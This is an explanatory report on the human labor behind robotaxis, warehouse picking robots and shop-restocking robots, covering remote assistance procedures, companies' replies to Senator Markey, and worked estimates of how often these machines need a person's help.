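# The human labor behind autonomous systems: how much there is, what it costs, and when systems fail to ask for it

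## What do the people behind an autonomous system do?

An autonomous system, in everyday usage, is a machine or program that carries out a task without a person directing each step. Robotaxis (taxis with nobody at the wheel), warehouse robots, AI chatbots and the software that filters social media posts are all called "autonomous", "automated" or "self-driving". People still do a good deal of the work. They answer questions the software cannot settle, retrieve stuck machines, and label the examples from which the software learned its task. Companies publish only part of the information an outsider would need to measure this labor. Because the labor costs money, companies have some reason to build systems that request human help less often than they should.

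Robotaxi developers have had to describe this work in writing. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey sent developers of driverless vehicles a list of questions about their remote staff. Seven companies replied, in a set of letters that opens with Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026). The letters are the companies' own accounts, and several companies withheld the numbers Markey most wanted, but the letters are fairly specific about procedure.

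### One request from start to finish

Suppose a robotaxi encounters an object in its lane that appears too large to drive over. This example comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard usually cited as J3016. The automated driving system, or ADS (the hardware and software that drive the car), stops the car. It has detected the object but cannot identify it, so it sends a request to a remote operations center.

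Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, described the next steps in its letter to Markey. Software matches the request to a free agent certified for that type of question. The agent has no particular car to look after and has not been watching this one. In the SAE example, the person looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and tells the car to proceed. At Waymo, the exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average. The agent then returns to Waymo's "work assignment pool" and takes the next request, probably from a different car.

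The ADS keeps working while it waits for an agent, and according to Waymo it resolves the vast majority of its requests by itself before an agent answers. When advice arrives, the ADS checks it against current sensor data and may follow it, delay it or reject it. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) includes a video of a delay. An agent suggests a route, but the car waits because a cyclist is about to enter it. Once the road clears, the car backs up to make space, then rejoins the road when the agent suggests it.

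Six of the seven companies, all but Tesla, cite this ability to refuse advice when they explain why remote advice is safe. It does guard against a bad path, but less well against a wrong answer to the question that prompted the request. If the agent mistakes a solid object for a bag, the ADS has limited means of catching the error, since it could not identify the object itself.

Other companies arrange the exchange differently. A car from Motional, another robotaxi developer, stops and sends a proposed plan with its question. The agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row to get around a blocked pickup area. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, plans for a truck to make a safe maneuver, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody answers. Engineers call the resulting state a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash when the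 trip cannot or should not continue. If Motional's agents cannot resolve a problem remotely, the car stays in that state and the company may send someone to it.

### Five kinds of work

That one request already touches several different jobs.

| Kind of work | What the person does | Who drives meanwhile | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote driving | Steers, brakes or accelerates from a distance | The remote person | Tesla staff moving a stuck robotaxi at low speed |
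| Remote assistance | Answers a question or gives advice | The ADS | A Motional agent approving a path around an obstruction |
| Continuous monitoring | Watches one or more machines for signs of trouble | The ADS, unless the person steps in | A control room that follows cars whether or not they send requests |
| Physical recovery | Goes to the machine and frees, moves or repairs it | Nobody, or the person on site | Field staff reaching a car that remote advice could not free |
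| Data labor | Produces, labels or grades the data used to train and test the system | Not applicable | Workers labeling objects in images |

Real jobs can fit more than one of these rows. Tesla's remote operators mostly give advice, but as a last resort they may take direct control of a robotaxi. The car must be stationary when they take over, and the software limits its speed to 10 mph. Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has built a tool that would let a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, to get it out of a fast lane and onto the shoulder. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training. Waymo does not count it as remote driving, though a broader definition might include it.

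It is less clear how much monitoring remote staff do. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that its remote staff monitor the fleet but are not "in the loop" until a request comes in. Waymo denies that its agents continuously monitor any vehicle or set of vehicles. The two companies may be describing much the same job in different words. If the jobs do differ, the difference matters for staffing, because monitoring takes up a person's whole shift, while answering requests takes up only the time needed to handle each one.

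Data labor also overlaps with assistance, since an agent's work to free a car may help train the driving software. Motional reports that path plans its agents review can become training data, with the aim of reducing later requests for help.

### Where J3016 draws the line

The most exactly defined boundary between these jobs is the one between remote assistance and remote driving. It depends on whether the distant person performs any of the dynamic driving task, which is the moment-to-moment work of steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road and responding to it. SAE International defines remote assistance as the "event-driven provision" of information or advice by a person at a distance to a driverless vehicle when the automated driving system (ADS) meets a situation it cannot manage. The ADS still performs the whole driving task. In remote driving, which under the standard "is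 not driving automation," the distant person performs some or all of that task in real time and has authority to overrule the ADS.

The distinction can change how engineers classify a vehicle. J3016 sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 3 the ADS drives, but a person must be ready to take over when it fails. At Level 4 the ADS can bring the car to a safe stop without help. SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) describes a driverless vehicle that needs human help to get past an obstacle. The vehicle is Level 3 if a person drives it past the obstacle remotely, and Level 4 if a person sends instructions and the vehicle makes the maneuver itself.

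A vehicle's SAE level does not measure how much human help it needs, for two reasons. First, a Level 4 delivery vehicle that parks itself by the roadside remains Level 4 even if a remote driver then returns it to its depot, because it reached safety without the driver. Second, the manufacturer assigns the level based on what it designed the system to do, and SAE concedes that no set of tests could conclusively verify the level.

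BSI (2023), the British national standards body, counts a person as driving remotely if they monitor the road with a view to "immediate and safety-critical intervention", even if they never touch a control. Under J3016, the same person becomes a remote driver only when they perform part of the driving task.

J3016 also avoids the word "autonomous", partly because the word obscures whether a vehicle depends on outside parties for important functions. SAE says a system that does should be called cooperative. This advice has had no visible effect on the industry's marketing.

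### What "a human was involved" can mean

Early in 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a US Senate hearing about the company's remote staff, some of whom work in the Philippines. One headline announced that Waymo's autopilot was "often just guys from the Philippines". The Autopian's *A Lot of the Reactions to Waymo AVs Using Human Intervention* objected that news outlets were treating the staff's role as a damaging revelation, although Waymo had described it publicly in May 2024. Waymo replied in a post, *Advice, not control* (2026), that its remote staff advise the cars but do not control them.

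*Behind the Curtain*, a Just Tech essay based on a year of research inside a robotics laboratory, describes a technology conference where a speaker asked a humanoid robot for a hug and the robot embraced him. Out of the audience's sight, an operator with a virtual reality headset was controlling its every movement. The operator supplied the robot's entire performance, whereas the agent who identified the bag supplied the car with one fact.

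The essay treats both as instances of hidden labor and concludes that machine autonomy is "a performance". The hug supports that conclusion well, but the Waymo case supports it much less if the company's description is accurate. A useful test for telling such cases apart is what would have happened with nobody there. The humanoid would have stood still from the start, while the robotaxi would have driven to the bag, stopped, and perhaps blocked a lane.

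Most of the evidence for the companies' descriptions comes from the companies themselves. Waymo also has a 2025 audit by the certification firm TÜV SÜD, which included a site visit of several days and examined whether the agents' work met the definition of remote assistance. The audit adds some support, but the auditors judged the work against a guide written by an industry consortium, the *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Use Case* (2023).

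### Escalation, intervention rate and handling time

Escalation means passing a case from an automated system to a person. The robotaxi's request is one example, and a moderation program also escalates when it sends a doubtful photograph to a human reviewer. The vehicle-safety researcher Philip Koopman told AutoVision News, in *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, that frequent calls might hurt a company's economics without being a safety problem. In Koopman's view, the danger is a vehicle that should have called but keeps driving without detecting that it needs help.

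The intervention rate is the number of human interventions per mile, trip, item or decision. It is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as an intervention. Suppose a fleet drives 10,000 miles and sends 100 requests for help. The software resolves 80 of them before anyone replies, agents answer the other 20, and 5 of those answers change the car's path. The rate is one per 100 miles if the company counts every request, one per 500 if it counts only answered requests, and one per 2,000 if it counts only answers that change the car's path.

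Real definitions vary at least this much. SAE's definition covers situations that the ADS "cannot manage", but Waymo's cars also send requests when the ADS could confidently proceed. Waymo's agents also check whether a car is occupied or clean, which is not help with driving. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, declined to give Markey a figure, arguing in part that companies' numbers are not comparable. That is correct, though the argument also helped the company avoid disclosing its own number.

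Handling time is the time a person spends on one request. It excludes the wait for a free agent and the network delay. At Waymo, the median one-way network delay is about 150 milliseconds from US centers and 250 milliseconds from centers abroad. Waymo grades its agents on correctness and handling time. Motional tracks the time needed to connect and resolve a request, which is longer than handling time, so the two measures are not directly comparable.

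### Where the idea comes from

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who studied the control rooms of industrial plants, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that a designer who tries to eliminate the human operator still leaves the operator "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". These tasks are an arbitrary collection, and the operator usually gets little support in doing them.

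Bainbridge then showed why such duties are hard. Operators take over when something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual, but skill fades without practice and automation has taken that practice away. They also cannot simply watch until they are needed. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments that found even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Operators who ran a plant by hand used to arrive fifteen to thirty minutes early to get a feel for what it was doing, but someone called in suddenly has no such preparation. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

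Bainbridge's paper argues from other people's studies in a few pages and reports no new experiment. Its argument has lasted, as the title of Strauch (2017) indicates: *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*. It applies most strongly to continuous monitoring and remote driving. It applies less to remote assistance, because nobody has to take the wheel quickly. Bainbridge recommended that a system shut itself down where doing so is simple and cheap, which is roughly what a robotaxi does when it pulls over.

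The writer and filmmaker Astra Taylor (2018) made a more political claim in *The Automation Charade*, coining "fauxtomation" for processes that pass as automated while people still do the work. Taylor's main example is the self-service kiosk at McDonald's, which a former chief executive of the company had hailed as a replacement for workers. Taylor watched the promotional video and saw that entering orders had passed from employees to unpaid customers, while employees carried food to the tables. Taylor makes the same point about social media, where users credit algorithms for clean feeds that human moderators have screened. The essay is a polemic and does not try to measure how common fauxtomation is. Its lasting contribution is the suspicion that employers gain from exaggerating automation, because workers who believe a machine is about to replace them ask for less.

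Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri's *Ghost Work* (2019) gave that name to the human labor behind apps, websites and AI systems, which companies often hide on purpose. The book describes people who step in when software falls short and people who label the examples software learns from. It draws on a five-year study with more than 200 interviews, according to a review in Jotwell.

One of Gray and Suri's cases resembles the robotaxi's request. An Uber driver shaves off his beard, and the selfie he takes for an identity check no longer matches the photograph on file, so the software suspends his account. A worker in Hyderabad, paid by the task, compares the two pictures under a time limit and clicks "okay", and the driver picks up his passenger. The worker is a composite character, but Gray and Suri estimate that roughly 13,000 US pickups a day depended on such a check. Unlike a Waymo agent, whose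 advice the ADS can override, the worker in Hyderabad decides whether the driver can work that evening.

Gray and Suri drew a general law from cases like this, that "the desire to eliminate human labor always generates new tasks for humans". Waymo may be an exception. It reports that its requests per mile have fallen materially as its software has improved, and it expects this to continue. The law could still hold if the miles grow faster than the rate falls, or if the work moves from answering requests to producing data. No one can tell whether either is happening without counts of the requests and of the hours people spend on them, and Waymo treats its request counts as a trade secret.

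## How often do robotaxis need human help?

None of the seven companies that answered Senator Markey would disclose how often its vehicles get help from a person. Waymo has, however, published its staffing, mileage and number of rides. Outsiders can use these figures to calculate only an upper limit on how much help its vehicles get, and that limit is high.

### What the seven companies told Senator Markey

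On February 3, 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey sent 14 questions to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. In one, he asked how often remote sessions occur, per mile or per trip, and what share of them end with a person's input changing the vehicle's driving plan. His staff sent follow-up questions, and his office reported the results in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The report's first finding is that every company refused to say how often remote sessions occur.

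Aurora, Nuro, Zoox and Tesla did not say how often their vehicles need help. Interiano, writing for Aurora, answered that the frequency "varies" and that the company is confident in its procedures. Nuro, which develops driving software for other companies' vehicles, replied that such details could create security vulnerabilities or reveal confidential information. Zoox described when its cars ask for help but not how often. Tesla skipped the question, though it answered the ones immediately before and after it.

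| Company | Answer on frequency | What remote staff may do |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | It "varies" | Give information or advice |
| May Mobility | Confidential, and not comparable between companies | Suggest driving choices, or approve ones the vehicle proposes |
| Motional | No rate, but one category fell from about 90% to about 6% of interactions | Approve or suggest a path, or direct the vehicle to move or stop |
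| Nuro | No figure | Give "limited, structured input" |
| Tesla | No answer | Give advice, change the path, nudge the car forward or back, reboot its systems, and as a last resort drive it at up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | No figure, but requests per mile are falling | Answer questions, suggest paths, check cabins |
| Zoox | No figure | Assess the scene, suggest a path |

Markey's staff found Tesla's silence the most worrying, partly because Tesla is the only one of the seven companies that lets remote staff drive its cars. They also pointed to its record of overstating what its cars can do, such as calling a system "Full Self-Driving" when it needs constant human supervision. Both are good reasons to want to know how often Tesla's robotaxis need human help, but neither is evidence that they need it often.

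The companies would not give detailed answers about how often their vehicles need human help, although four of them (May Mobility, Motional, Nuro and Zoox) gave Markey's staff figures for network delay to within tens of milliseconds in the follow-up correspondence. Waymo confirmed that it keeps "detailed internal metrics" on requests, broken down by city and time of day, because it needs them to plan staffing.

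Markey's staff argue that frequent human help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy. Waymo replies that the raw number of requests "is not material" to understanding how well its driving system performs. Its cars sometimes request help when they could proceed without it, so a large count might reflect caution rather than an inability to drive unaided.

Markey asked Waymo for the raw count of requests and the share of sessions in which a person's input changes the driving plan. Waymo withheld both numbers. Its objection to the raw count is valid, but the share would address most of it. If the cars send many requests they do not need, the share will be low, and publishing it would support Waymo's case.

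Waymo's letter is imprecise about how many requests people answer. In one sentence, the company writes that "a significant portion" of requests end without an agent giving advice and that "a vast majority" are resolved by the software before an agent answers. The first phrase could mean 30%, which would leave people to answer 70 of every 100 requests. The second can hardly mean less than 80%, which would leave them at most 20.

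### What Motional's percentages mean

Motional was the only company to offer a number about its requests. It told Markey that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 involved getting around unusual static obstacles, and that the share is now about 6% after improvements to lane changing and other avoidance maneuvers.

This is a change in the mix of requests, and their total number could have fallen sharply or stayed the same. Suppose Motional's cars needed help 100 times over some distance in 2022, 90 times for static obstacles and 10 times for everything else. If the other 10 requests stayed constant, those for static obstacles must have fallen to fewer than one, and the total to about 11, a drop of almost 90%. But the total could also have stayed at 100, with 6 requests for static obstacles and 94 for other things. The cars might, for example, have moved to busier streets and run into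 new kinds of trouble.

Motional implies something closer to the first explanation, which is probably also closer to the truth, since the company names the driving skills that improved. Still, Motional must know the total, and it left it out. Its experience also may not apply to other fleets. Markey's staff note that Motional's vehicles typically operate with a person on board to supervise, and that person can deal with problems that would otherwise go to a remote agent.

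### How many requests could 70 agents answer?

Waymo said on February 17 that about 70 remote assistance agents are on duty worldwide at any given time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that each week drives more than four million miles and gives more than 400,000 rides. At a Senate hearing in early February, its safety chief had declined to elaborate on how many remote staff the company has, Futurism reported.

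Keeping 70 people on duty at all times takes 70 × 168 = 11,760 agent-hours a week, which would require nearly 300 people working 40-hour weeks. At four million miles and 400,000 rides a week, that is roughly 340 miles and 34 rides per agent-hour.

Waymo does not publish how much of a shift agents spend handling requests or how long each request takes, so both must be assumed here. Agents cannot be busy every minute, because cars would then often have to wait for one, and Waymo's average answer arrives within seconds. Half the time is a reasonable guess. If each request takes 30 seconds, an agent who is busy half the time can handle 60 an hour. Spread over 340 miles and 34 rides, that is one request per 5.7 miles, or about 1.8 per ride.

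| Handling time | Requests per agent-hour | Miles per request | Requests per ride |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 180 | 1.9 | 5.3 |
| 30 seconds | 60 | 5.7 | 1.8 |
| 120 seconds | 15 | 23 | 0.44 |

These figures are upper limits on how many requests the staff could answer under the given assumptions, and the true number may be much lower. A company that wants quick answers at busy times will have idle agents at quiet times. The 70 also include Waymo's Event Response Team, whose members deal with collisions, police and tow trucks, and so have less time for ordinary requests. But if agents are busy for more than half of their shifts, the limit is higher, and it doubles if they are busy for their whole shifts.

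It is hard to say which row is most accurate. Agents answer within seconds on average, which seems to support the shorter times. But Waymo's agents don't return to the pool until the car has acted on their advice, so they may stay with a request for some time after answering it.

The table also covers only the requests that take up an agent's time. The cars send more requests than this if, as Waymo reports, the software resolves most of its questions before an agent does. Suppose it resolves nine in ten before an agent opens the request. If the rest take 30 seconds each, the same 70 people could keep up with cars that send a request roughly every half mile. The published figures don't set an upper limit on how many requests the cars send.

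### Does a typical ride involve a person?

The share of rides that need help depends on how requests are spread across rides, since ten requests might come from ten rides or from one. If requests fall on rides independently and at random, with an average of *m* per ride, the share of rides with at least one request is 1 − e^(−*m*). For 30-second requests, *m* is at most about 1.8, so the share is at most 83%. The maximum is 36% for 120-second requests and over 99% for 10-second requests.

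If Waymo's agents are working near capacity, a person could be involved in most rides or in only about a third. If the agents are mostly waiting, very few rides involve one. Requests probably come in clusters, because a blocked street can produce several in a row, and clustering lowers the share of rides affected. The published figures are consistent with a typical passenger getting help from a remote agent on every trip or going months without any.

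Public records from California suggest that the per-ride numbers in the table are somewhat too high. Waymo's reports to the state's regulator, compiled by the independent tracker Platform Aeronaut, show at least 1.22 million trips and 8.2 million miles in February 2026, or 6.7 miles per trip. Waymo's worldwide figures work out to 10 miles per ride. If both sets of figures are right, California accounts for about three-quarters of Waymo's weekly rides but only half of its miles, and rides elsewhere average about 20 miles. That is long for a city taxi ride, even counting the empty driving between passengers.

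Waymo does not explain the gap. Its total may include miles driven outside the passenger service, for instance in cities where it has not yet opened. A car that makes a request every 5.7 miles makes about 1.2 requests per California trip, not 1.8. Passengers would notice fewer than that, because they were aboard for only 57% of the California miles. For the rest, the cars were waiting for a booking or driving to a pickup.

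The agent count is now old. In February Waymo served six US cities. By September 1 it served 13 metropolitan areas, according to *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026), and it was not disclosing its fleet sizes. No later count of agents appears to be public. A second count would be useful even without a request rate. If miles had grown by half and the number of agents had not changed, the maximum possible help per mile would have fallen by a third, which would give some outside support to Waymo's statement that its cars need less and less help.

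### Cruise in 2023

The robotaxi company Cruise, then owned by General Motors, grounded its fleet in the fall of 2023 after a serious collision. That November, the *New York Times* reported that Cruise had 1.5 operations workers per vehicle. Two people familiar with the operation told the paper that these workers intervened to assist the cars every 2.5 to five miles.

Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, replied on Hacker News, an online forum for programmers, that the company's cars were assisted remotely 2% to 4% of the time on average, in complex urban environments. Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles* reproduces his reply. A company spokesperson, Tiffany Testo, later added that a remote assistance session typically occurred every four to five miles and that there was one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. Testo said the cars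 often opened a session before it was certain that they would need help, and that assistants told them which way to go but did not control them.

The newspaper's 1.5 workers per vehicle and the company's one assistant per 15 to 20 cars count different people. Keeping one assistant's seat filled around the clock takes about four full-time employees, so one seat per 15 to 20 cars requires 0.2 to 0.3 of an employee per car. The other 1.2 or so workers per car must have done other work, presumably in depots and on the street. Using the 1.5 figure as a measure of remote assistance overstates it about fivefold.

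In Gizmodo's summary, the assistance center was helping out "pretty much all the time", which is true of the center but not of each car. In a fleet of 400 cars that each get help 3% of the time, about 12 are getting help at any given moment. The center is therefore almost always helping at least one car, even though each car drives without help 97% of the time.

Cruise's numbers also provide a check on the guesses behind the Waymo calculation. If each car is in a session 2% to 4% of the time, an assistant with 15 to 20 cars is busy 30% to 80% of the time, which is consistent with the guess of half. At an assumed average speed of 15 mph, a car takes 16 to 20 minutes to cover the four to five miles between sessions, and 2% to 4% of that is about 20 to 50 seconds. The guess of 30 seconds per request was therefore about right for Cruise, though Waymo's requests may be quicker or slower.

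One can also put Waymo's figures into Cruise's terms. Waymo's cars together drive 340 miles per hour for each agent on duty, which corresponds to about 23 cars in motion at an average of 15 mph. If the agent is busy half the time, each car has a person's attention for about 2.2% of its driving time. A higher average speed would raise the share.

The 2.2% figure for Waymo is within the range that Cruise reported in 2023, which critics treated as an embarrassment. Waymo's cars may still get less help than Cruise's did, because the 2.2% is an upper limit based on a guess about how busy the agents are, while Cruise's figure was measured. Waymo also reports that its request rate has fallen substantially over time. But the staffing numbers alone do not show that Waymo needs less help per hour of driving than Cruise did, although people often cite them as if they did.

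Vogt also wrote that with cars getting help 2% to 4% of the time, "there isn't a huge cost benefit to optimizing much further", especially as human review is so useful in some situations. If Cruise really saw it that way, it felt little pressure to cut its cars' requests for help, and so had little reason to make them ask too rarely. But Vogt was defending Cruise in the middle of a crisis and had good reason to make the cost of help sound small.

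### Why vehicles per agent is a poor substitute

Without an intervention rate, commentators use the number of vehicles per agent instead. For Waymo, this is about 43 (3,000 vehicles divided by 70 agents). A commentary on Human Progress, a website that collects evidence of improving living standards, cites the ratio as proof that the system handles the vast majority of driving situations without asking for human input. It adds that anyone who still calls these cars remote-controlled "now has hard data to contend with".

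The second claim is correct. Nobody can steer 43 cars at once, or even 23, so people in the Philippines can't be secretly driving Waymo's fleet. The first claim goes too far if it is about requests, as its wording suggests. With 43 vehicles per agent, agents could still handle a request from each vehicle every couple of miles, provided that each request is short.

The ratio also depends on which vehicles one counts. Waymo's 3,000 cars are its whole fleet, including those charging, being cleaned or parked for the night. Cruise's 15 to 20 may have been cars on the road, since Testo gave the figure alongside a statement about time on the road. If one counts only cars in motion, Waymo's ratio falls from 43, more than twice Cruise's, to about 23, not far above Cruise's.

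A staffing ratio can reflect the law more than the technology. Chinese regulators long required about one remote safety operator for every three vehicles on the road, according to the same commentary, and have since loosened the rule. They were concerned about traffic safety and the jobs of millions of taxi drivers. Under the rule, companies such as Baidu, Pony.ai or WeRide would have had to staff at that level however rarely their cars needed help. The difference between one to three in China and one to 43 at Waymo is therefore weak evidence of whose cars drive better.

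The ratio also varies during the day. Zoox told Markey that it monitors in real time how busy its remote staff are. When they are too busy, it brings in more of them, shifts sessions to another center or reduces the number of robotaxis available to passengers. A shortage of remote staff can therefore limit how many working robotaxis Zoox has in service at a given moment.

### California's count of stopped cars

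The closest thing to an official count of robotaxis needing help comes from California. The California Public Utilities Commission announced a new requirement for robotaxi operators to report "stoppage events", in which a vehicle stops for 120 seconds or more and cannot proceed without outside assistance, such as an answer from a remote agent (CPUC, 2024).

This is a narrow measure. If an agent answers within seconds, as Waymo's do on average, the car moves off long before the two minutes are up and the request isn't counted. A stoppage event therefore means that help came late or the problem was hard to solve. Waymo argues that the measure is too broad in another way, because only an expert who reviews each stop can tell whether the car needed the help it got.

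Hardly anyone outside the commission can see the stoppage data. Platform Aeronaut counted about 2.35 million rows in the public version of Waymo's trip records for the second quarter of 2025. The public file on stoppages across the fleet has three rows, and the file on individual stoppages has one. Waymo claims confidentiality for the fleet stoppage data in its quarterly reports.

On December 20, 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. After reports that Waymo cars had stopped in traffic lanes and in the middle of intersections, the commission asked for an explanation. Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and logged 1,593 stoppage events, almost two per vehicle. In over 96% of these, the car eventually continued on its own. In the others, about 60 at most, someone had to retrieve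 the car.

Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and sometimes send a remote agent a request to confirm that it is safe to go. For the first few hours this worked without notable problems. At about 5 p.m. these requests rose well above their usual level, and agents took longer to respond. Some cars waited at dark intersections for an answer, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

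The episode qualifies what Waymo told Markey less than three weeks after making this filing. In its letter, Waymo said its software keeps making decisions while a request is open and usually finds the answer by itself. In the filing, it said cars "wait until their requests are addressed". Both accounts can be true, since a question about a dark intersection may differ from most others. If so, some requests matter much more than the average one, and many of them can arrive at once. An average rate per mile would hide both facts. The 70 agents might have plenty of spare time over a year and still be far too few for one evening in San Francisco.

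Waymo says its total of 1,593 stops that evening includes some with ordinary causes, such as a congested merge or a stationary vehicle ahead. Working out how many were due to the power failure would require subtracting the number for a normal Saturday, which Waymo keeps confidential.

Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dead traffic lights, so that staff can act sooner. It can also now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests they send. This second change shows that the request rate is partly a design choice. Waymo can lower it by giving its cars better information or by letting them proceed when they are less sure, and people outside the company couldn't tell which it had done from the rate alone.

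## How much human help do warehouse, delivery and shop robots need?

Makers of warehouse, delivery and shop robots disclose somewhat more about human help than robotaxi companies do. Some report the share of work their robots do without help, and others report how many robots one person can look after. Nearly all of these figures come from companies with a commercial interest in them, and the figures measure different things. For example, a robot that picks 98% of its items without help may still need a person for 5% of its working time.

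### How a picking robot gets help

A picking robot is an arm, usually with suction cups at the end, that takes items out of a bin and puts them in a box or on a conveyor. A camera photographs the bin. Software finds the objects in the image, proposes places to grip them, and gives each proposal a confidence score. The arm then tries the grip with the highest score.

When a robot cannot finish a case by itself, engineers call it an exception. The software may not find a grip that scores high enough, perhaps because the item is new or partly hidden under another. The arm may lift two items at once, which a weight sensor can detect. Or the scanner may fail to read a label, so the system has no destination for the parcel.

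Plus One Robotics, which sells vision software for these arms, sends exceptions to remote workers it calls "crew chiefs". Its chief executive, Erik Nieves, said in Logistics Matters' *Supervised autonomy* that the robot requests help over the cloud when its confidence falls below a threshold.

The remote worker sees the camera's image. If the problem is the grip, the worker marks a point on the item, and the software calculates how the arm should reach it. If the gripper holds two items, the worker can have the arm put them back and try again. If the label is bad, the worker can type in what the scanner missed or send the parcel to someone on site. In a simpler case from Plus One Robotics' *A Day in the Life of a Crew Chief*, a crew chief sees a picture of an empty blue bin and clicks "Empty", and the robot moves on to the next bin.

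All of this is remote assistance, since the arm still makes its own movements. It works only when the system detects a problem. If two thin packets stick together and look like one, the software may treat them as one item without flagging a problem, and a customer gets both. Exception rates don't count such undetected errors, so a low rate can mean that the robot picks well or that it fails to detect many of its errors.

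### From exceptions to hours of work

Suppose a robot attempts 600 picks an hour, 2% of them become exceptions, and each exception takes a person 15 seconds to handle. The robot then needs help 12 times an hour, which takes 3 minutes of human time. A worker who handled exceptions without a pause could cover 20 robots.

| Exception rate | Exceptions per hour | Human time per robot, per hour | Robots per fully occupied worker |
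|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 | 1.5 minutes | 40 |
| 2% | 12 | 3 minutes | 20 |
| 5% | 30 | 7.5 minutes | 8 |

If each robot makes *r* picks an hour with an exception rate of *p*, and each exception takes *t* seconds to handle, one worker can cover at most 3,600 / (*r* × *p* × *t*) robots. Halving either the exception rate or the handling time doubles that maximum.

As with robotaxi agents, the real number has to be lower, because a worker who is always busy keeps robots waiting. The formula also shows that an exception rate can understate how much of a person's time exceptions take. At this speed, a 2% exception rate takes up 5% of each hour, because an exception lasts longer than a normal pick.

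### What Plus One and Amazon disclose

The crew chief with the empty bin reports being able to control "20 or more robots simultaneously". That matches the 2% row, but it would equally match a 1% rate with 30 seconds per exception, or a 4% rate on robots that work at half the speed. The figure also describes what one person can handle, and it comes from the website of Plus One Robotics, which sells the service. The company's product page promises that crew chiefs will solve exceptions "within seconds", but it doesn't give an exception rate either.

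In Plus One Robotics' *The Missing Middle*, Nieves presents this arrangement as a middle way between conventional factory automation, which needs few people but can do only what it was programmed to do, and surgical robots, which are flexible but need one surgeon each. A crew chief is supposed to give many robots the flexibility that a surgeon gives one. Whether this makes business sense depends almost entirely on the exception rate. At the 5% rate in the example above, the "force multiplier" is at most 8.

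Crew chiefs also do work that an exception rate would not include. According to Plus One Robotics' *Robots work. People rule*, they often spot a torn suction cup before on-site staff do, and arrange for spare parts.

Amazon has many more robots than Plus One's customers, but its best-known figure does not measure how often they need help. In 2025 the company said that Vulcan, a warehouse robot with a sense of touch, could handle about 75% of the types of items in its warehouses and could call on a human colleague when it could not move something. Vulcan does not necessarily need help with the other 25% of picks, because Amazon may send difficult items to human pickers from the start, in which case they never become exceptions. A company can therefore lower its exception rate by giving its robots easier work, and the rate will not count the people who do the harder work.

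### Why a stopped arm costs less than a stopped car

A robot making 600 picks an hour misses two or three during a 15-second pause. The arm stays in place and carries no passenger, and the robots beside it can usually keep working. A robotaxi that stops in a traffic lane delays everyone behind it, as Waymo's cars did during San Francisco's power failure, and may cause a collision.

A warehouse can therefore set a cautious threshold and let its robots request help often, at least when somebody can answer quickly. Without remote help, each stop takes up more time. Vision Systems Design's *AI-Driven Robots Handle High-Speed Logistics Sorting and Depalletizing* describes a clothing retailer whose staff had to shut its robots down to correct packages by hand. The repeated stops and starts wasted time, so the retailer brought in Plus One's remote service to reduce them.

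But mistakes in a warehouse also usually do little harm. An arm that drops a shirt can pick it up again, and a wrong shipment typically means a return for the seller. If a second try costs less than a person's time, the robot should sometimes just try again. A warehouse robot will therefore not necessarily ask for help more often than a car, because although it has less reason to guess just to keep moving, a wrong guess also does less harm.

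Warehouses also differ from roads in who is harmed by a mistake. When a warehouse robot makes a bad pick, most of the loss falls on the firm that sets the threshold for asking for help, or on its customer. A robotaxi's mistake can injure a cyclist who has no dealings with the company. So if firms do make their systems ask for help too rarely, warehouse picking is one of the less likely places to find it.

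### Shop robots in Japan, helped from Manila

The most detailed public account of people helping robots outside road traffic concerns robots made by Telexistence, a Tokyo company. The robots work behind the refrigerated shelves of convenience stores, restocking cans and bottles. In 2025 the news site Rest of World visited the Manila office from which workers at another company, Astro Robotics, help the robots.

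Outsource Accelerator's *Filipinos steer Japan’s robots as AI jobs move offshore* gives two widely repeated figures from that article, that the robots falter about 4% of the time and that each operator manages up to 50 of them. Rest of World's reporter saw the operators at work but could hardly have counted failures across hundreds of shops, so the 4% presumably came from one of the companies.

It is not clear what the 4% is a share of. If robots need a person for 4% of their running time, an average of two out of every 50 need one at any given moment, and a single operator cannot help both at once. Either each operator covers fewer than 50 robots, or the 4% is a share of something other than time.

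The 4% may be a share of drinks. Telexistence (2026) says its current model can put out up to about 1,800 drinks a day. At that rate, 4% would be 72 failures per robot per day, and an operator with 50 robots would have 24 seconds for each. Across 300 robots, there would be 15 failures a minute. That seems more frequent than what Rest of World described. The opening of its article, which appears in Human Progress' *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run by Workers in the Philippines*, describes someone "occasionally" putting on a virtual-reality headset to recover a can that a robot has dropped. The robots may well run far below their maximum, or operators may fix most failures without the headset. The 4% could also refer to whole restocking rounds. Each reading implies a different amount of work, so the figure is of little use until one of the companies says which is right.

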